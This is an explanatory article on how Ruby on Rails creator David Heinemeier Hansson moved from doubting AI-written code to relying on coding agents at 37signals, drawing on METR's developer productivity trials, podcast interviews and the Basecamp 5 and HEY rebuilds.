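Hansson blamed the training data. The models had learned from beginners' tutorials, simplified Stack Overflow answers, and a lot of material by people who didn't know much themselves. Senior programmers started on the same material, he argued, but then learned to weigh trade-offs by working on companies' private code. He thought the next big leap would probably require training models on a lot of that private code, and he couldn't see how that would happen.

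The leap came within a year, and he credited it mainly to the tools around the models. In August 2026 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wasn't sure Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model that changed his mind, was much smarter than the model he had used in the summer of 2025. By June 2026 he was saying on the On Rails podcast that agents could learn to write better code from the huge amount of existing Rails code.

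Hansson never opposed AI writing code in principle. He thought AI's resemblance to junior programmers might be a good sign, since the best juniors become seniors, and he ended the post by hoping it would "age badly within a few short years". But he worried that in the meantime senior programmers, himself included, would start approving poor code and stop learning.

### Fixing one thing and breaking five

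In the July 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Hansson where he would fail if he tried to vibe code Basecamp or HEY. Hansson had tried to build real software this way and replied that "you actually fail really early". AI produced something that only looked as if it worked. The software might leak secret keys or store passwords as plain text, but he expected AI to get better at that. The bigger problem came when the programmer wanted to change something. He mentioned Pieter Levels, an independent developer who had built a flight simulator with AI and found that, beyond a certain size, fixing one thing broke five others. Bad programmers have the same trouble once a program gets complicated, and Hansson again found the similarity almost encouraging.

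Somebody therefore still had to be able to judge the code, which was the basis of his reply to Fridman that good editors must first be writers. The argument is stronger for a program's internal code than for what users see. A customer who has never written any Ruby can notice that the number of overdue to-dos is wrong, but probably can't tell that the fix will make the next three changes harder.

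METR (2026), a research organization that studies what AI systems can do, ran a trial from February to June 2025 to test whether AI saved experienced open-source developers time. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers then recorded how long each task took. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks.

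| Trial | Developers | Change in time when METR allowed AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | Ten from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first result fits Hansson's experience quite well, since the developers were also experienced and the trial ended shortly before he spoke to Fridman. But METR measured the time for whole tasks, so the 19 percent figure doesn't show how much time went on checking AI's code. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers also believed AI had sped them up. Hansson had a similar impression in July 2025, when he told Fridman he could see AI making his company more productive, even though he wouldn't yet hand an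 agent a whole project.

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates how much AI helped. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure. Some said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Hansson cared most about quality, and neither trial's main result measures it.

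### The flickering light bulb

Slashdot's *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Still Can't Match Most* (2026) reported on 16 January that Hansson still thought AI wrote worse code than most junior programmers he had worked with. He had told the podcast *Next Token* that AI was like "a flickering light bulb", which lit up everything for a moment and then left him in the dark again. He was writing most of his code by hand and didn't feel that his company, 37signals, was falling behind. He doubted that a company could fire half its programmers and still go faster. People had written 95 percent of the code for Fizzy, 37signals' new tool for organizing work as cards on a board.

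The date is puzzling, because nine days earlier Hansson had published *Promoting AI agents*, in which he called agents fully capable of "production-grade contributions to real-life code bases". He had probably recorded the interview well before the coverage, since Slashdot called the podcast recent but gave no recording date. Such delays are normal. 37signals published *AI Revisited* on 21 January, although Hansson had recorded it in the week of his 7 January post. Fizzy came out in December 2025, and in the interview he already knew roughly how much of it people had written, so he probably recorded *Next Token* in late 2025. The interview fits his later account if he spoke before trying Opus 4.5 in late November, but if he spoke in December, he came round more slowly than he remembers.

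The 95 percent figure is credible. In July 2026 Hansson said again, in 37signals' *AI challenges in software development*, that people had written the vast majority of Fizzy by hand. But the figure measures how the company worked that year. A team whose technical head doesn't want AI writing code in his editor will produce mostly handwritten code, even if AI could have written more of it.

### Opus 4.5 and the promotion

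Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Hansson told Fridman in August 2026 that he tried it on a couple of tasks two days after its release and found the result "uncannily close to what I would've written". In *AI Revisited*, the 37signals podcast episode from January, he said he was already testing new models every month in early 2025, on real problems in real code. He kept seeing promise in them but didn't want to keep the work they produced.

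In January he gave a more modest account than in August. He said an agent's work was often about 80 percent finished and he usually did the last 20 percent himself, though he sometimes threw it all away. In one test, he asked five models to build the same connector to let AI agents use an application. Each took about two and a half to six minutes, and all five versions worked. He didn't like any of them enough to keep, but he used their ideas in his own version.

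Opus did better with a bug in Rails that Hansson had no time to investigate. It attached a debugger to the running program, tried a couple of wrong explanations, and then found the change that caused the bug. It also wrote a patch that Basecamp could use until somebody fixed Rails itself. Hansson admitted he wouldn't have done this work himself that day. This kind of result is also easier to check than a design, because a developer can test whether the bug is gone.

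*Promoting AI agents* therefore marked a real but limited change in Hansson's position. He had used agents to fix small bugs, finish substantial features and draft larger projects, always under supervision. For professional work, he still considered unsupervised vibe coding "an aspirational dream". If he kept to his standards of quality and cohesion, he was nowhere close to having agents write 90 percent of his code, as some people online claimed to do.

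This also shows how the 90 percent forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned out at Hansson's own company. Hansson had been right to doubt the forecast. METR mentions that Claude Code accounted for about 4 percent of the changes submitted to GitHub in early 2026. Other AI tools made the total higher, but it was probably still far below 90 percent.

### How designers damaged Basecamp 5

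37signals had been working on Basecamp 5 since about spring 2025. Programmers wrote it without agents for the first half of the project, and the company began using agents around December. By February 2026, near the end of the project, it was letting designers add features themselves by prompting. The designers knew what the features should do and could now try them with real data without waiting weeks for a programmer.

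Most of their changes looked reasonable individually, but Hansson told Fridman that together they "destroyed the architecture of the system", and programmers had to clean it up by hand. In the July podcast, he blamed this partly on AI's willingness to do whatever people asked. A human programmer might have offered a designer 90 percent of a feature for a tenth of the complexity. The AI wrote 700 lines where 35 would have done, and never suggested that the designer ask for something simpler. This is another example of the premise trap, but the faulty assumption can now be in the request.

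Under a new rule at 37signals, designers could still do whatever they needed to get a feature working on a test server, but a senior programmer had to review any Ruby or JavaScript before it went into the product. The programmer could throw all that code away and keep only the design. Hansson said this was still much faster than the old process, and that people minded losing code less when they hadn't written it.

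The episode supports his argument about editors, at least for the models of early 2026. The designers could tell whether a feature was pleasant to use, but only programmers could see what twenty such features were doing to the code. Hansson said in July that this might no longer be true by the end of the summer. He also missed the ideas that sometimes came when a designer and a programmer spent three weeks on a feature together, and that they wouldn't have had in two days.

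In September 2026, Hansson changed his mind about the lesson. In his opening talk at Rails World, the annual Rails conference, he called the return to review by hand clearly the wrong conclusion, according to FastTube's Japanese summary, *DHHが語る「手書きコードの終わり」とエージェント時代のRails* (2026). He thought everything would probably have worked as intended if the company had waited a little for Fable, a stronger Anthropic model that came out in June. He may be right, but the programmers had already repaired the code, and 37signals didn't repeat the experiment.

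### Code that nobody typed

Hansson used agents most extensively on Omarchy, his Linux distribution, which packages the operating system with his choice of programs and settings. In August 2026 he told Fridman that he hadn't written any of the code in its new version, Quattro, by hand. He had reviewed the general shape of all of it and every line of the most critical parts, but hadn't looked at much of the user interface code. He contrasted this with Basecamp and HEY, where development had proved "surprisingly tricky" to speed up fully with agents. Both are older and larger than Omarchy, and many paying customers depend on them.

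By the September talk, Hansson was applying the approach to HEY too. According to FastTube, 37signals had decided a few weeks earlier to stop routinely writing code by hand. If an agent fails, a programmer may still write the code for a while, but the company then tries to fix the cause. The company was rebuilding HEY as six native applications, one for each platform, with a mail server in Rust. Hansson told the agents what he wanted and never looked at the Rust code. When he asked who in the audience still wrote a good deal of code by hand every week, about five people raised their hands, though his introduction may have discouraged others from doing so.

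In *What About Rails?*, the Rails developer Norman agreed that judging agents' work only by its results was fine for small applications and easy problems, as long as a person checked those results. But he argued that 37signals' experience might not carry over to other companies, because it succeeds through product design and marketing rather than by solving hard technical problems. Hansson had said he produced 150,000 lines of code in August, compared with about 30,000 in a whole year before AI. Norman pointed out that Hansson had undermined this comparison by admitting that much of the August code was verbose Rust. In 2024, one of Hansson's complaints about AI's code had been its length.

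### "I have the same opinions"

Hansson maintains that only the tools changed. On the Pragmatic Engineer podcast in April 2026, he conceded that this was perhaps "self-serving" but said his opinions were the same and the facts were different. He said much the same to Fridman in August. But in June he told On Rails that he had "flipped" on whether he needed to write the code himself. He also said that several times in the past year he had had to reverse his view of how to use AI.

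Hansson's statements about code quality in 2024 and 2025 support him. He named the faults he saw in AI-written code, hoped they would disappear, and kept testing new models to see whether they had. He never claimed that AI would always write bad code. When he began to accept agents' work, he still held it to the standard he applied to junior programmers. In April 2026 he said he wouldn't merge sloppy Ruby from an agent or a junior programmer.

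His reasons for typing code himself are harder to reconcile with the claim. He had said he would retire rather than give up the joy of typing code, and better models don't replace that joy. He had also refused to become a project manager, and agents bring a programmer closer to that role than autocompletion did. In September he announced that he had "retired from being a professional programmer", which was literally consistent with his earlier statement about retiring.

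He also overstates how little was on offer in 2025. He had already tried Claude Code and found it too slow and "a little too dumb". These complaints were about the tool, since agents did become more capable and, once they could divide up a task, much faster. But others had seen more in the same tools. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, was already asking managers to consider whether AI could do a job before they hired anyone. Hansson told Fridman at the time that Lütke was further ahead than he was, and in 2026 he said that Lütke had seen the future earlier.

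By September 2026, even his standard of quality had changed. *El 11S para los artesanos del software* (Muñoz, 2026) contrasted the Hansson of July 2025, who considered code an art, with the one on stage, who no longer read what his agents wrote. Hansson could reply that the facts had changed again, since code that people neither read nor edit doesn't need to be beautiful. But in 2024 he had warned senior programmers against approving code they hadn't properly examined, and he now thought that reading it should be the exception. He predicted that this would apply to virtually all programmers at virtually all companies by the end of 2026, although he had said when doubting Amodei's forecast in July 2025 that no one could predict "even six months ahead".
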